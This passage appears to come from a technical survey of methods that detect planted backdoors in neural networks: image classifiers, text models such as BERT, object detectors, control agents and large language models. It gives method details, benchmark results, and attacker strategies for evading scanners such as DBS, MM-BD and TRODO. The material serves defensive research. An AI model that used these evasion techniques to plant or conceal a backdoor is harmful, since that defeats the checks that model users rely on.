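Some triggers work only on images from a single class, so to find them the program has to search for a trigger for every pair of original class and target class. A model with 23 classes has 506 such pairs, and one with 1,000 classes has 999,000. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-class model from TrojAI's second round in 15 hours.

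Their own method, K-Arm, spends its time on the most promising searches. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play next. Each class or pair of classes is one arm. After two short rounds of optimisation on every arm, the program repeatedly chooses one arm and tries to shrink its mask further. It chooses at random 30% of the time, and otherwise takes the arm with the highest score:

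score = (first mask size − current mask size) / seconds spent + 100,000 / current mask size

Suppose the mask for class A has shrunk from 3,000 to 1,000 in ten seconds, and the mask for class B from 900 to 800 in the same time. Class A scores 200 + 100 = 300, and class B scores 10 + 125 = 135. The program continues with class A although its mask is still larger. Once progress slows, the second term makes up most of the score, so classes with smaller masks score higher. Because some choices are random, a target that started badly can still be selected later.

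Such second chances are valuable because early results are often misleading. After the first rounds, the real target had the smallest mask in only 60 to 70% of a sample of backdoored TrojAI models. By the end of the search, the share was about 90%. In the remaining tenth, the real target never had the smallest mask, so more time would probably not have helped.

K-Arm can also discard arms before the search begins. The poisoned training that enlarges the target's row of weights in the last layer also tends to raise the target's score on clean images. The program keeps a class only if its score ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images, or 90% for pairs. On ImageNet, this left about 20 of the 1,000 possible targets.

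Shen and colleagues compared the methods on models from the first four TrojAI rounds, leaving out those whose trigger was a photo filter:

| Method | Accuracy, round 1 | Seconds per model, round 1 | Accuracy, rounds 2–4 | Seconds per model, rounds 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | 624 | 57% | about 32,000 |
| K-Arm | 90% | 276 | 79% | 1,773 |
| K-Arm, arms discarded first | not run | not run | 78% | 139 |
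| The same, with a symmetry test | not run | not run | 89% | 278 |

The scheduler cut running time by 56% in the first round, which had only five classes per model. In the later rounds, the full method cut it by about 99%. The full method was also more accurate than an exhaustive search, because searching the clean classes at length sometimes turns up a small mask that has nothing to do with a backdoor. The symmetry test in the last row addresses these false alarms.

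K-Arm uses a fixed limit instead of the outlier test, and flags a TrojAI model if its smallest mask is below 300. The researchers studied this and other settings on 40 labelled models from the second round. A user with a different image size or architecture would need a few labelled models to choose a new limit, though far fewer than most weight analysis methods need.

### Text classifiers

The search for an image trigger depends on making small changes, which text does not allow. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers. BERT, a widely used text model, has about 30,500 tokens and 768 numbers in each embedding. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so gradient descent cannot move gradually from one to the other.

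The program could instead change the embedding freely, but it then tends to find embeddings that don't match any word. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues) gives an example from a TrojAI model whose trigger was the word "immensity". A free search found an embedding that changed the model's answer on all 20 test sentences. The nearest real word, "lankan", changed the answer on only a quarter of them.

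Newer methods search among weighted mixtures of tokens. A mixture might be 70% "cat" and 30% "dog", and the program can change these percentages gradually. The search still has to end at a single token, because an attacker can only type real ones. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, achieve this with a method known as DBS. It gives each token *j* an adjustable number *w*ⱼ and computes the token's share of the mixture as

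αⱼ = e^(*w*ⱼ/λ) / Σₖ e^(*w*ₖ/λ)

Here λ is the temperature and has nothing to do with the λ in Neural Cleanse. The shares always add up to 1. With three tokens whose numbers are 2, 1 and 0, lowering the temperature has this effect:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% | 0% |

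A high temperature lets the program explore mixtures of many tokens, and the penalty changes smoothly from one mixture to the next. But many of these mixtures fool even a clean model, because its training data included nothing like them. At a low temperature, the program has to commit to one token, and the penalty changes so sharply that gradient descent usually gets stuck on the wrong one. DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it during the search. The real trigger works at every temperature, so the search can narrow around it.

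The program checks its progress at regular intervals:

1. If the penalty is below a set bound, it halves the temperature.
2. If the penalty is above the bound, it multiplies the temperature by 5, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the numbers *w*ⱼ.
3. If the mixture has narrowed to single tokens and the penalty is still below the bound, it saves them as a likely trigger.

The second step works because the program can detect a dead end. The attacker has trained the model to respond reliably to the trigger, so a correct answer must have a very small penalty, and the search should back up if the penalty is larger. Most optimisation problems lack this check because nobody knows how good the best solution is. Shen and colleagues found that the scanner raised more false alarms without the falling temperature and missed more backdoors without the backtracking.

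DBS correctly classified 90.5% to 97.5% of text models from TrojAI's sixth to eighth rounds. It took about 200 seconds per sentiment model and 530 to 600 seconds per model that finds names or answers questions. A genetic algorithm, which tries out tokens without gradients, took six to nine times as long and classified 64% to 85% of the models correctly. DBS also needed some labelled models, because the researchers chose its alarm threshold using a quarter of the models in each training set.

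PICCOLO is designed to recover trigger words that consist of several tokens. For example, BERT splits the trigger "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". A search that adjusted the three tokens independently found "im", "van" and "duty", which do not form a word and worked as a trigger only 70% of the time. PICCOLO finds "immensity" by searching among 7,000 common words and changing all the tokens of a word together. On the test models from the sixth round, adjusting tokens independently lowered PICCOLO's accuracy from 90.7% to 81.9%.

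Long triggers remain difficult to reconstruct. One TrojAI model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it reliably activated the backdoor, but a set of three did. One of those three ranked only 330th in PICCOLO's list of likely trigger words, and the first 330 words form almost six million combinations of three.

Liu and colleagues avoid having to find the whole phrase. They ask whether the model is unusually sensitive to any one of the likely words, even if that word alone does not change the answer. The test uses the internal vector in which the model summarises a sentence before classifying it. The program first trains a simple linear classifier to tell from this vector whether a sentence contains the word. The classifier's weights θ show which entries of the vector reveal the word. Next, the program varies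 each entry over its normal range and records how far the model's preference for the target moves, which gives a second list *I*. Finally, it multiplies matching entries and adds the products:

*d* = θ₁*I*₁ + θ₂*I*₂ + …

Suppose the vector has three entries and *I* is (5, 1, 0), so the decision depends mainly on the first entry. A word with θ = (2, 0, 1) gets *d* = 10, while a word with θ = (0, 2, 1) gets 2. The first word's θ is largest in the entry that matters most to the decision, which suggests that the word belongs to the trigger. PICCOLO flags the model if *d* exceeds a threshold that the researchers chose by experiment.

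Across 3,839 text models with 17 kinds of backdoor, PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9. An adapted method for attacking text models reached 0.70, and T-Miner, which trains a second network to write triggers, reached 0.53. Recognising partial triggers gives weaker proof, because a user who gets an alarm from the sensitivity test has a suspicious word but no phrase that reliably makes the model misbehave.

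All these methods try each possible answer as the target, which works when a model can only output "positive" or "negative". For a model that writes free text, the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out, so the search needs a different starting point.

### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it, so its backdoors can do more than change a label. A trigger can make an object vanish, make one appear where there is nothing, or move a box away from its object. A scanner that searched for all of these separately would have to try every target class, every trigger position and every place where a box might end up. A 300-by-300-pixel image has about two billion possible boxes.

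*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues) reduces all these attacks to misclassification by counting "background" as a class. SSD, a common type of object detector, always computes 8,732 boxes for an image of this size, then hides all but a few because they contain only background. When an object vanishes, the class of its box has changed to background. When a box appears to move, the original box has changed to background and a hidden one nearby has changed to the object's class.

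The scanner then narrows the search in stages. It first pastes random patches onto objects, records which other classes gain the highest scores, and keeps the five most promising pairs of original and target class. It places candidate triggers only on or near the object, on the assumption that a distant trigger would rarely work in many scenes. For each pair, it briefly tries to push all the nearby boxes towards the target class at once. A few boxes usually respond more than the others, and the scanner concentrates on those. The search therefore reveals where a false object will appear, so the researchers don't have to guess in advance.

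Attackers can also make a trigger very specific by adding correctly labeled examples with near-matches of the trigger to the training data. The model then learns to react only to the exact trigger, so an approximate reconstruction has little effect. ODSCAN makes an exact match more likely by searching only for polygons, whose corners it can move gradually. It therefore relies on the trigger being a polygon, an assumption that may suit other models less well than it suits TrojAI models.

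ODSCAN classified an average of 94% of 594 TrojAI object detectors correctly, compared with 61% for six image scanners that Cheng and colleagues had adapted. It took about 431 seconds per model in the programme's thirteenth round. Several older scanners averaged 50 hours per model in the tenth round, which had a ten-minute limit. The older methods weren't built for this task, so the comparison mostly shows how much of the search the researchers could leave out.

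### Triggers that the search misses

A size test can find only small triggers. If the smallest mask in the ten-class example had been 85 instead of 20, its index would have been 1.8 and the model would have passed. In Wang and colleagues' tests on traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, the mask no longer stood out once the planted square was larger than 14 by 14, about a fifth of the image. The limit depends on the model. The largest trigger they could detect covered 18% of the image for handwritten digits, but 39% for face recognition with 1,283 classes, because the masks for clean classes were larger too.

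Several targets in one model can hide each other from the outlier test. If five of the ten classes had masks of size 20, the median would fall to 61 and each small mask's index would fall to 0.7. In the traffic-sign model, detection became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The search still recovered every trigger correctly and only the outlier test failed, so a person looking at the masks could have noticed the backdoors. A fixed limit like K-Arm's does not have this weakness.

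When a model has several triggers for the same target, one search finds only one of them, so the others may still work after that trigger is removed. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions and had to repeat the search and repair three times before all nine stopped working.

A photo filter has no small mask. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a mask of 0.1 everywhere has a size of about 5,000, far above K-Arm's limit of 300. The mask formula is also unsuitable because it blends every image with the same fixed pattern, while a filter that increases contrast makes dark pixels darker and bright ones brighter. TrojAI teams typically used reference models to find filters and kept trigger inversion for polygons.

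Other triggers change from one input to the next. In text, the trigger can be a sentence structure, such as an opening clause with "when you", or a pattern of replacing words with certain synonyms. DBS correctly classified 95% of models as backdoored or clean when the trigger was a sentence structure, and 100% when it was synonym replacement. It probably succeeded because these triggers introduce recurring words, which a search for fixed tokens can find. However, each test had only 40 models, and the reported accuracies use a threshold that suited those models.

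Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on eight backdoored image models in which every picture had its own trigger. K-Arm's first step, which looks for classes with raised scores on clean images, identified all eight with no false alarms on eight clean models. Reconstructing the triggers added nothing, because the masks for the target classes were not unusually small.

Every method assumes something about how an attacker changes the input. *UNICORN* attributes existing methods' failures on unfamiliar triggers to these assumptions, and proposes a formal definition that covers many kinds of trigger. One way to widen the search is to transform the image into another representation and look for a small change there. A change that affects every pixel may be small in a representation that separates colour or style from shape. But a wider search can also find more changes that fool a clean model, so it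 needs a better way to reject false alarms.

Attackers who know the method can also work against it. In one test, they stopped training a text model on the trigger once the penalty was fairly low, so that the real trigger would no longer look exceptional to DBS. With a mild version of this attack, DBS was still right for 80 to 85% of the models. A stronger version reduced its accuracy to between 55 and 65%, but the trigger then worked only about half the time. Attackers faced a similar trade-off with K-Arm's first step. Suppressing the target's raised score on clean images cut detection from 100% to 40%, but it also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 80% to 65.5%, a loss that a buyer would probably notice. Both experiments were small, and a cleverer attack might evade detection with less damage to the trigger or the model's accuracy.

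### Natural triggers and false alarms

Clean models have shortcuts as well. If one person in a set of face photographs always wears the same unusual glasses, a network may learn to recognise that person by the glasses. It may then mistake anyone else who wears them for that person, although nobody planted a backdoor. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) uses this example to explain natural triggers. Trigger inversion finds natural triggers for the same reason that it finds planted ones, so they are a major source of false alarms.

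Small patterns that make a clean network mistake one class for another are especially common between similar classes. Pasting a dog's nose onto a picture of a cat may be enough to make a network answer "dog". In a clean model from TrojAI's fourth round, K-Arm found a small pattern that made the model classify one traffic sign as another. The pattern resembled the symbol in the middle of the second sign.

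K-Arm's symmetry test uses this similarity. If two classes are alike, a small pattern should turn either one into the other. A planted trigger usually works in only one direction, so the reverse takes a much larger change. Suppose the mask from class A to class B has a size of 50 and the mask from B to A has a size of 900. The second is 18 times as large, which suggests a backdoor. Sizes of 60 and 70 would suggest a natural trigger. The program divides each pair's score by the score of the reverse pair and gives priority to pairs with a high ratio.

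This raised K-Arm's average accuracy on the second to fourth rounds from 78% to 89%, and doubled the time to 278 seconds. No other change to the method improved accuracy as much on these rounds. The researchers use the test only for triggers that affect a single class, because they found the confusion rarely arises when a trigger has to work on all classes. An attacker could probably defeat the test by planting a trigger in each direction, and a backdoor between two very similar classes might look natural even if the attacker made no extra effort.

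TrojAI's testers took the best scanner from each team and looked for clean models that at least half of these scanners misclassified. They found 126 such models among the 1,730 clean test models in the first twelve rounds, or about 7%. In the fourth and fifth rounds, these models tended to have received stronger training against adversarial examples than other clean models. Half of those in the fifth round were trained on grocery reviews, one of eleven sets of training text. The testers had not yet shown that these models contained natural triggers. The scanners may instead have handled unfamiliar training data badly.

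A second experiment tested for natural triggers directly. The testers took clean and backdoored traffic-sign models from the eleventh round and optimised patches to cause a consistent mistake. Large patches often worked even on clean models, because the network treated the patch as the main sign in the picture. Small patches that covered 5 to 15% of the sign, like the planted triggers, were much weaker. Apart from those that shared an original class or target with a planted trigger, none of the small patches succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The testers concluded that natural triggers had not distorted the programme's scores.

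This seems to conflict with the gain from K-Arm's symmetry test. Part of the reason may be that the two experiments used models from different rounds. The number of images may also matter. K-Arm used fewer than 20 clean images per class and required its trigger to work on 99% of them, and a pattern that fits so few images may do much worse on new ones. A user can easily check for this by keeping some clean images out of the search and trying the recovered trigger on them. If its success rate drops sharply, the pattern is probably not a planted trigger. Success rate alone is not enough for ODSCAN, because natural patches often fool object detectors more than half the time and its reconstructions of very specific triggers may succeed only 50 to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also uses the detector's confidence in each changed box.

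Natural triggers need not be patches. In another exploratory study, TrojAI's testers trained a model to recognise buildings and other sites in satellite images. Its error rate for military facilities differed significantly between images taken from 8 to 9 a.m. and those taken at other times. The testers had tried many time windows and reported the most striking one, so the reported effect is probably exaggerated. They did not check whether such weaknesses cause false alarms. Their work on language models leaves the same gap, because it examined how models react to planted trigger words and did not measure how often natural ones occur.

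## Detecting a backdoor from how the model responds to chosen inputs

Trigger inversion works only if the real trigger resembles the kind of change the program searches for. Response analysis avoids this restriction by looking for side effects of the backdoor in the model's responses. The inputs may be clean examples, triggered examples or random noise, depending on the method. A statistical test or a classifier trained on reference models then flags suspicious responses.

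### Control agents

A control agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, and it learns during training from rewards and penalties which actions lead to good outcomes. *TrojDRL* (2019) shows how an attacker can plant a backdoor in such an agent by adding a trigger to a small share of its observations and changing the rewards that follow. The attack works even if the attacker cannot change the agent's recorded actions. Leading defences for classifiers did not work on these agents.

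In TrojAI's control rounds, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The SRI International team looked for backdoors in how the agent reacts to clean states, which contain no trigger. From each state, the agent computes a score for each possible action and an estimate of future reward, called the value. The team's program then calculates the Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how much each of these outputs would change if a given input number rose slightly.

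Reese and colleagues illustrate the difference with a state near lava. In the clean agent, some derivatives are negative, which makes it less likely to move into the lava. The backdoored agent has no such negative derivatives, probably because of the manipulated rewards. A clean agent always loses reward when it enters lava, so it learns to associate lava with a low value. A backdoored agent has also trained on episodes in which entering lava was rewarded, which weakens the association.

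Such an agent can still avoid lava in normal use. Suppose an agent can only move forward or turn, and turning always scores 1. Let *s* be 1 if the square ahead is safe, *l* be 1 if it is lava and *r* be 1 if the trigger is present:

| | Clean agent | Backdoored agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score for moving forward | 2*s* − 3*l* | 2*s* + 2*r* |
| Safe square ahead | 2, moves forward | 2, moves forward |
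| Lava ahead | −3, turns | 0, turns |
| Lava ahead, trigger present | −3, turns | 2, walks into the lava |
| Derivative with respect to *l* | −3 | 0 |

Without the trigger, the two agents behave identically, but the derivative for lava tells them apart.

SRI's program collects the Jacobians from many clean states, along with the entropy of the agent's choices, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the possible actions. A neural network trained on known clean and backdoored agents then decides whether the agent has a backdoor, and the order of the states doesn't affect its answer. With enough states from long episodes, the program reached an AUC of 0.99 on the first grid world. It reached 0.98 on a changed version without any retuning, although a results table in the same report lists 1.00 for both. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya,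 Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method also works on agents with modified architectures.

Both tests involved the same danger, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that drives a car or controls a machine. A user would also need reference agents and a way to generate realistic states. States where the agent is close to failing are probably the most informative, and Reese and colleagues suggest using trigger inversion to find more of them.

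### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each input feature a number that describes its influence on a prediction. A Boston University team used such maps to scan neural networks that detect malware in PDF files. In the simplest version, the attribution of feature *i* is

*x*ᵢ × ∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the feature's value and *L* is the loss, the penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer. A backdoored model should give unusual importance to the features that make up its trigger. The team computed maps for clean and backdoored reference models and trained a classifier to distinguish them.

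The simple formula misses features whose effect has levelled off. Suppose the loss rises by the same amount as a feature until the feature reaches 1, then stays flat. At a value of 2, the derivative is 0, so the attribution is 0, although the feature has raised the loss by 1. Integrated gradients, a refinement that the team also used, averages the derivative along a path from a baseline to the actual value. From a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. But if the user chooses a baseline of 2, perhaps because that is the feature's average value, the attribution is 0 again.

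This dependence on the baseline is a known weakness of the method. The AUC on the PDF malware round was "up to 0.99", which is the best result, and a typical one may be lower. Reese and colleagues do not specify whether the inputs contained triggers, which matters to a buyer who has only clean files. They warn that attribution may not work for object detection, where triggers usually cause no clear anomaly in the maps.

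*Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) applies attribution to neurons in the network's second-to-last layer. Given a clean picture of a stop sign, the program calculates which neurons would contribute most to a different answer, such as "speed limit". If that answer is the backdoor's target, the calculation picks out the few neurons that encode the trigger. The program then excites these neurons and measures how accuracy changes, repeating the test for every possible target. In a backdoored model, accuracy falls quickly. A separate trained network uses these changes to classify the model as clean or backdoored. This approach needs no triggered inputs, but it assumes that training has concentrated the trigger in a few neurons.

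### Signatures that need triggered inputs

SRI's team also studied weight gradients, which describe how much a small change in each weight would change the loss on a given input. If the input activates the backdoor, the gradients describe the network's behaviour around that point, which the weights alone may not reveal. The program summarised the gradients in histograms and passed them to a trained classifier. On one round, the team also tried confusion statistics. These are the AUCs, with those of the team's weight-histogram classifier for comparison:

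| TrojAI round | Weights | Weight gradients | Confusion statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.68 | 0.90 | not reported |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.67 | 0.91 | not reported |
| Object detection, February 2023 | not reported | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The gradients clearly helped in the first two rounds but were no better than guessing in the object detector round. Reese and colleagues suggest that the inputs may not have activated the backdoors, or that the many kinds of trigger in that round may have left inconsistent traces.

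Confusion statistics are simpler. For each triggered input, the program counts how often the detector assigns each label to objects of each class. If a trigger makes the detector miss zebras, the counts for zebras change while those for other animals barely do. The classifier ignores the order of the classes, so it can recognise this pattern whichever class the attacker chose. Its cross-entropy on the object detection round was 0.59, modestly better than the 0.693 from always answering 0.5.

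Several text scanners rely on triggered inputs too. In backdoored BERT models, the trigger word attracts most of the model's attention (the weighting that determines how much each word influences the others), whatever the rest of the sentence is about. A scanner can use this pattern as a sign of a backdoor. Another scanner, TABDet, reduces the model's final scores on triggered inputs to a fixed-length summary, so the same detector can check models that classify sentences, answer questions or find names.

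A buyer seldom has triggered inputs, because anyone who knows the trigger already knows about the backdoor. The buyer could use candidate triggers from trigger inversion, but the scan would then take as long as the inversion search and fail when that search finds nothing useful. These signatures are therefore better for improving an inversion scanner's final decision than for replacing the scanner.

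### The largest possible margin

MM-BD needs neither triggered nor clean inputs. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, a different team from the one behind Neural Cleanse, start from a classifier's logits, the scores that it computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. For each class *i*, the program looks for the input that gives this class the largest possible lead over all others:

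*r*ᵢ = maxₓ [*g*ᵢ(*x*) − maxₖ *g*ₖ(*x*)], with *k* ≠ *i*

Here *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the logit of class *i* on input *x*. The program starts from 30 images of random noise, changes their pixels step by step to increase the lead, and keeps the largest lead it finds. The final image need not resemble a trigger, since only the size of the lead matters.

The method assumes that the target class of a backdoor has an unusually large maximum lead, or margin. A simple linear classifier, which applies each class's row of weights *w*ᵢ directly to the pixels, shows why. Suppose it classifies every training image with a margin of at least τ. For an image *x* from class *s*, this means

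*w*ₛ·*x* − *w*ₜ·*x* ≥ τ

When the attacker adds the trigger *v*, the target *t* has to win by the same margin:

*w*ₜ·(*x* + *v*) − *w*ₛ·(*x* + *v*) ≥ τ

Adding the two inequalities gives

*w*ₜ·*v* − *w*ₛ·*v* ≥ 2τ

If the true class normally leads by at least 5 points, the trigger must shift the difference between the target and true classes by at least 10 points, 5 to cancel that lead and 5 to give the target the same lead. Deep networks are not linear, but a similar effect is plausible. The same trigger appears in many training images, while real birds or trucks vary, so the network overfits to the trigger, which raises the target's logit and lowers the others.

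To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, the program sets it aside and fits a gamma distribution, a common curve for positive numbers, to the rest. If *F* is the probability that an ordinary margin falls below the largest one, and the model has *K* classes, the p-value is

*p* = 1 − *F*^(*K* − 1)

The program flags the model if *p* is below 0.05. With *F* = 0.999, it flags a model with 10 classes (*p* = 0.009) but not one with 100 classes (*p* = 0.094), because a model with more classes is more likely to have an ordinary margin that is high by chance.

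Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested MM-BD on image classifiers with five trigger patterns, including a single changed pixel, a small patch and a faint chessboard over the whole image. They trained 30 models for each attack, or 10 for TinyImageNet, and counted a detection only if the program also named the right target:

| Dataset | Backdoors detected, by attack | False alarms | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|
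| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 77–100% | 13% | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 90–100% | 0% | 115 |
| TinyImageNet | 90% | 0% | 503 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 73–100% | 10% | 37 |

On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected between 33% and 100% of backdoored models, raised false alarms on 43% of clean models and took about 11 times as long as MM-BD. MM-BD's false alarm rate was above the 5% that its threshold should allow, probably because nine ordinary margins are too few to estimate a distribution well. A stricter threshold of 0.005 eliminated MM-BD's false alarms but lowered its detection rate from 91% to 82%.

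Weak backdoors are harder to find. In tests of an attack where the poisoned images keep their correct labels, MM-BD detected all ten models when the trigger worked 94% of the time, six of ten when it worked 65% of the time, and one of ten when it worked 11% of the time. MM-BD also did worse on point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. It detected seven of ten backdoored models and flagged two of ten clean ones, possibly because clean models of this kind often have natural triggers.

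The test fails if every class is a target, because no ordinary margins remain for comparison. The margins themselves still separated backdoored from clean models well, but using them requires a threshold set from labelled models. Severely unbalanced training data can cause the test to flag a clean network, because the network may become overconfident about a class with far more examples than the others.

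An attacker who controls training can also evade the test. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained a model to keep the target's margin low and the other margins high. Its trigger still worked 96% of the time, and its accuracy on clean images was 88.75% instead of about 91%. The test gave it a p-value of 0.34, far from a suspicious result. They stress that the extra training took almost 11 hours for one pass through the data, but that would hardly deter a serious attacker.

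MM-BD did much worse on TrojAI models. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues ran it on six sets of the programme's image classifiers. Its accuracy was 69% and 73% on the two earliest sets but 51% to 56% on the other four, where guessing would give about 50%. Training the classifiers against adversarial examples may explain part of the drop, since it lowered MM-BD's accuracy from 79% to 62% in another of their experiments. It cannot explain all of it, because accuracy was already 56% in the second round, before NIST began training its models this way. A scanner that makes no assumption about the trigger's shape can still be unreliable on unfamiliar models.

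### Images unlike the training data

Mirzaei's team developed its own scanner, TRODO, which tests how easily a model becomes confident about images that belong to none of its classes. The method assumes that a backdoor creates blind spots, regions in which the network mistakes unfamiliar images for familiar ones. A small change should then be enough to move an unfamiliar image into such a region. The scan has four steps:

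1. Create unfamiliar images by heavily distorting a few clean examples. If the user has none, distort images from TinyImageNet instead.
2. Record the model's confidence in each image, meaning its highest class probability.
3. Change each image slightly in the direction that most increases this confidence, up to a fixed limit.
4. Average the increase over all images and flag the model if it exceeds a threshold.

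The limit and the threshold come from a separate classifier that the user knows to be clean. The limit is the smallest change that raises this classifier's average confidence to 0.5. Suppose both models have ten classes and start with an average confidence of 0.1, so the clean classifier gains 0.4. If the same amount of change raises the suspect model's average confidence to 0.9, its larger gain of 0.8 suggests a backdoor.

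This idea is supported by a proof for linear models and an approximation of two-layer networks. In these models, a backdoor increases sensitivity to small changes by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the share of poisoned examples and the size of the trigger. A small trigger in a small share of the training examples may therefore have little effect on sensitivity.

They tested TRODO on image classifiers trained on five datasets, with eight kinds of attack:

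| Models | TRODO with clean examples | TRODO without them | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target class | 90.7% | 79.4% | 79.3% |
| One target class, trained against adversarial examples | 87.3% | 77.0% | 62.1% |
| Every class a target | 87.5% | 79.2% | 48.7% |

Clean examples improved TRODO's accuracy by about 11 percentage points when there was one target class. Without them, TRODO was no more accurate than MM-BD on ordinary models with one target, but it was much more accurate on the other two groups. Its accuracy was between 77% and 86% on the first five TrojAI sets and 61% on models from the eleventh round. It took two to three minutes per model on the earlier sets and about 16 minutes on the eleventh round.

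TRODO's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10 models, it was right 96.8% of the time with images from STL-10, a collection of similar objects, but 78.7% of the time with pictures of clothing. For models that read handwritten digits, accuracy was higher with clothing (94.6%) than with STL-10 (70.9%). Mirzaei and colleagues conclude that the images should resemble the training data without belonging to it. A buyer who doesn't know the training data could easily choose unsuitable images.

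The scanner's accuracy also depends on the target confidence, which is 0.5 by default. On digit models, accuracy fell from 91% at 0.5 to 89% at 0.4 and 75% at 0.3. The default was the best of seven settings on four of the five datasets, but results rose and fell irregularly around it, so another collection of models might need a different setting. The researchers also trained models to evade the scanner. The more effective of their two attacks lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 75.9% when every class was a target, and the other lowered it from 90.7% to 85.3% when there was only one target.

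### Competition between internal representations

A scanner can also skip the input and test the network's later layers directly. *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, NDSS 2025) does this by splitting a classifier at one of its layers. The first part turns an image into a latent representation, a list of internal values, and the second part turns that list into an answer. The method assumes that a backdoor changes how strongly the representations of different classes influence the answer when the scanner mixes them.

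The relative competition score measures this influence. Let *v*₁ be a representation that leads to class 1 and *v*₂ one that leads to class 2. The score is the smallest share β for which the mixture

(1 − β) *v*₁ + β *v*₂

leads to class 2. Suppose *v*₁ gives class 1 a lead of 6 points, *v*₂ gives class 2 a lead of 4, and the second part of the network is linear. The mixture changes its answer at β = 0.6. If a backdoor raises the lead from *v*₁ to 36 points, the share rises to 0.9.

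A preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10 used real triggered images to represent the target class. When the trigger worked on every class, the target's average score was 0.65, compared with the two averages charted for a clean model, 0.44 and 0.52. When each image had its own trigger, the target's average fell to 0.17. When the trigger worked on only one class, that class stood out instead of the target, with an average of 0.32, because its representations were easily overridden. A scanner therefore has to look for both unusually high and unusually low scores.

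A buyer has no triggered images, so BARBIE constructs the representations from the model itself. It searches for two sets of internal values for each class, one that reflects normal behaviour and another that should exaggerate any abnormality. Unlike trigger inversion, it does not have to find an image, or a change to an image, that would produce these values. BARBIE then calculates several indicators from the scores and flags the model if they fall outside the range for clean models.

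Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE on more than 10,000 models, trained on four image datasets with 14 types of attack. Compared with seven other methods, it improved the average true positive rate by 17% for triggers that work on every class, 28% for triggers that work on one class and 43% for triggers that differ from image to image. It also had fewer false positives. Against attacks designed to give clean and triggered images similar representations, it detected 99.98% of backdoored models.

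These results are promising, especially for triggers that inversion tends to miss. But the method relies on knowing the normal range of scores, and a clean model with one unusually easy or difficult class might score outside that range. The four datasets (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a ten-class subset of ImageNet) are also standard research benchmarks. MM-BD did well on similar datasets but was near chance on TrojAI models, so BARBIE needs testing on models from an independent source.

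## Searching a language model for hidden outputs and triggers

An attacker can train a large language model to output any sentence when the input contains a trigger, so a scanner has to search for an unknown trigger and an unknown target sentence at the same time.

The trigger alone is hard enough to find. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens and the trigger may be up to *S* tokens long, the number of candidates is

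*V* + *V*² + … + *V*^*S*

according to Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has 32,000 tokens, which gives about a billion candidates of two tokens and 3 × 10²² of five. Real triggers can be longer still. One in the TrojAI language models was "Ice formations in the Titlis glacier cave".

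Searching among weighted mixtures of tokens, as DBS does, avoids testing every candidate but requires a known target. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that when the target is also unknown, the penalty fluctuates so much that the search settles on neither a trigger nor a target.

A string that makes a model produce the target output is, by itself, only weak evidence of a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards the answer "positive" because of what the word means. A clean language model will also write almost any sentence if the prompt asks it to repeat that sentence.

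The usual gradient-based searches did badly in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* recounts that they reached a recall of about 0.16 on Pythia, a family of open language models. Recall measures how much of the planted triggers a method recovers, and picking random sentences did about as well. Bhasin and colleagues explain that most strings found by such searches are accidents of training rather than planted triggers.

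### Searching for the target first

Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, leave the trigger aside and search for the target. Their scanner relies on how a language model learns a fixed text. The model predicts each token from everything before it, so a poisoned training example with the target *t*₁ *t*₂ *t*₃ … adjusts a series of predictions:

P(*t*₁ | prompt, trigger)

P(*t*₂ | prompt, trigger, *t*₁)

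P(*t*₃ | prompt, trigger, *t*₁, *t*₂)

Only the prediction of the target's first word has to depend on the trigger. After that, the target's earlier words strongly predict the next one. Unless clean training examples begin the same way as the target, training does little to teach the model a different continuation for prompts without the trigger.

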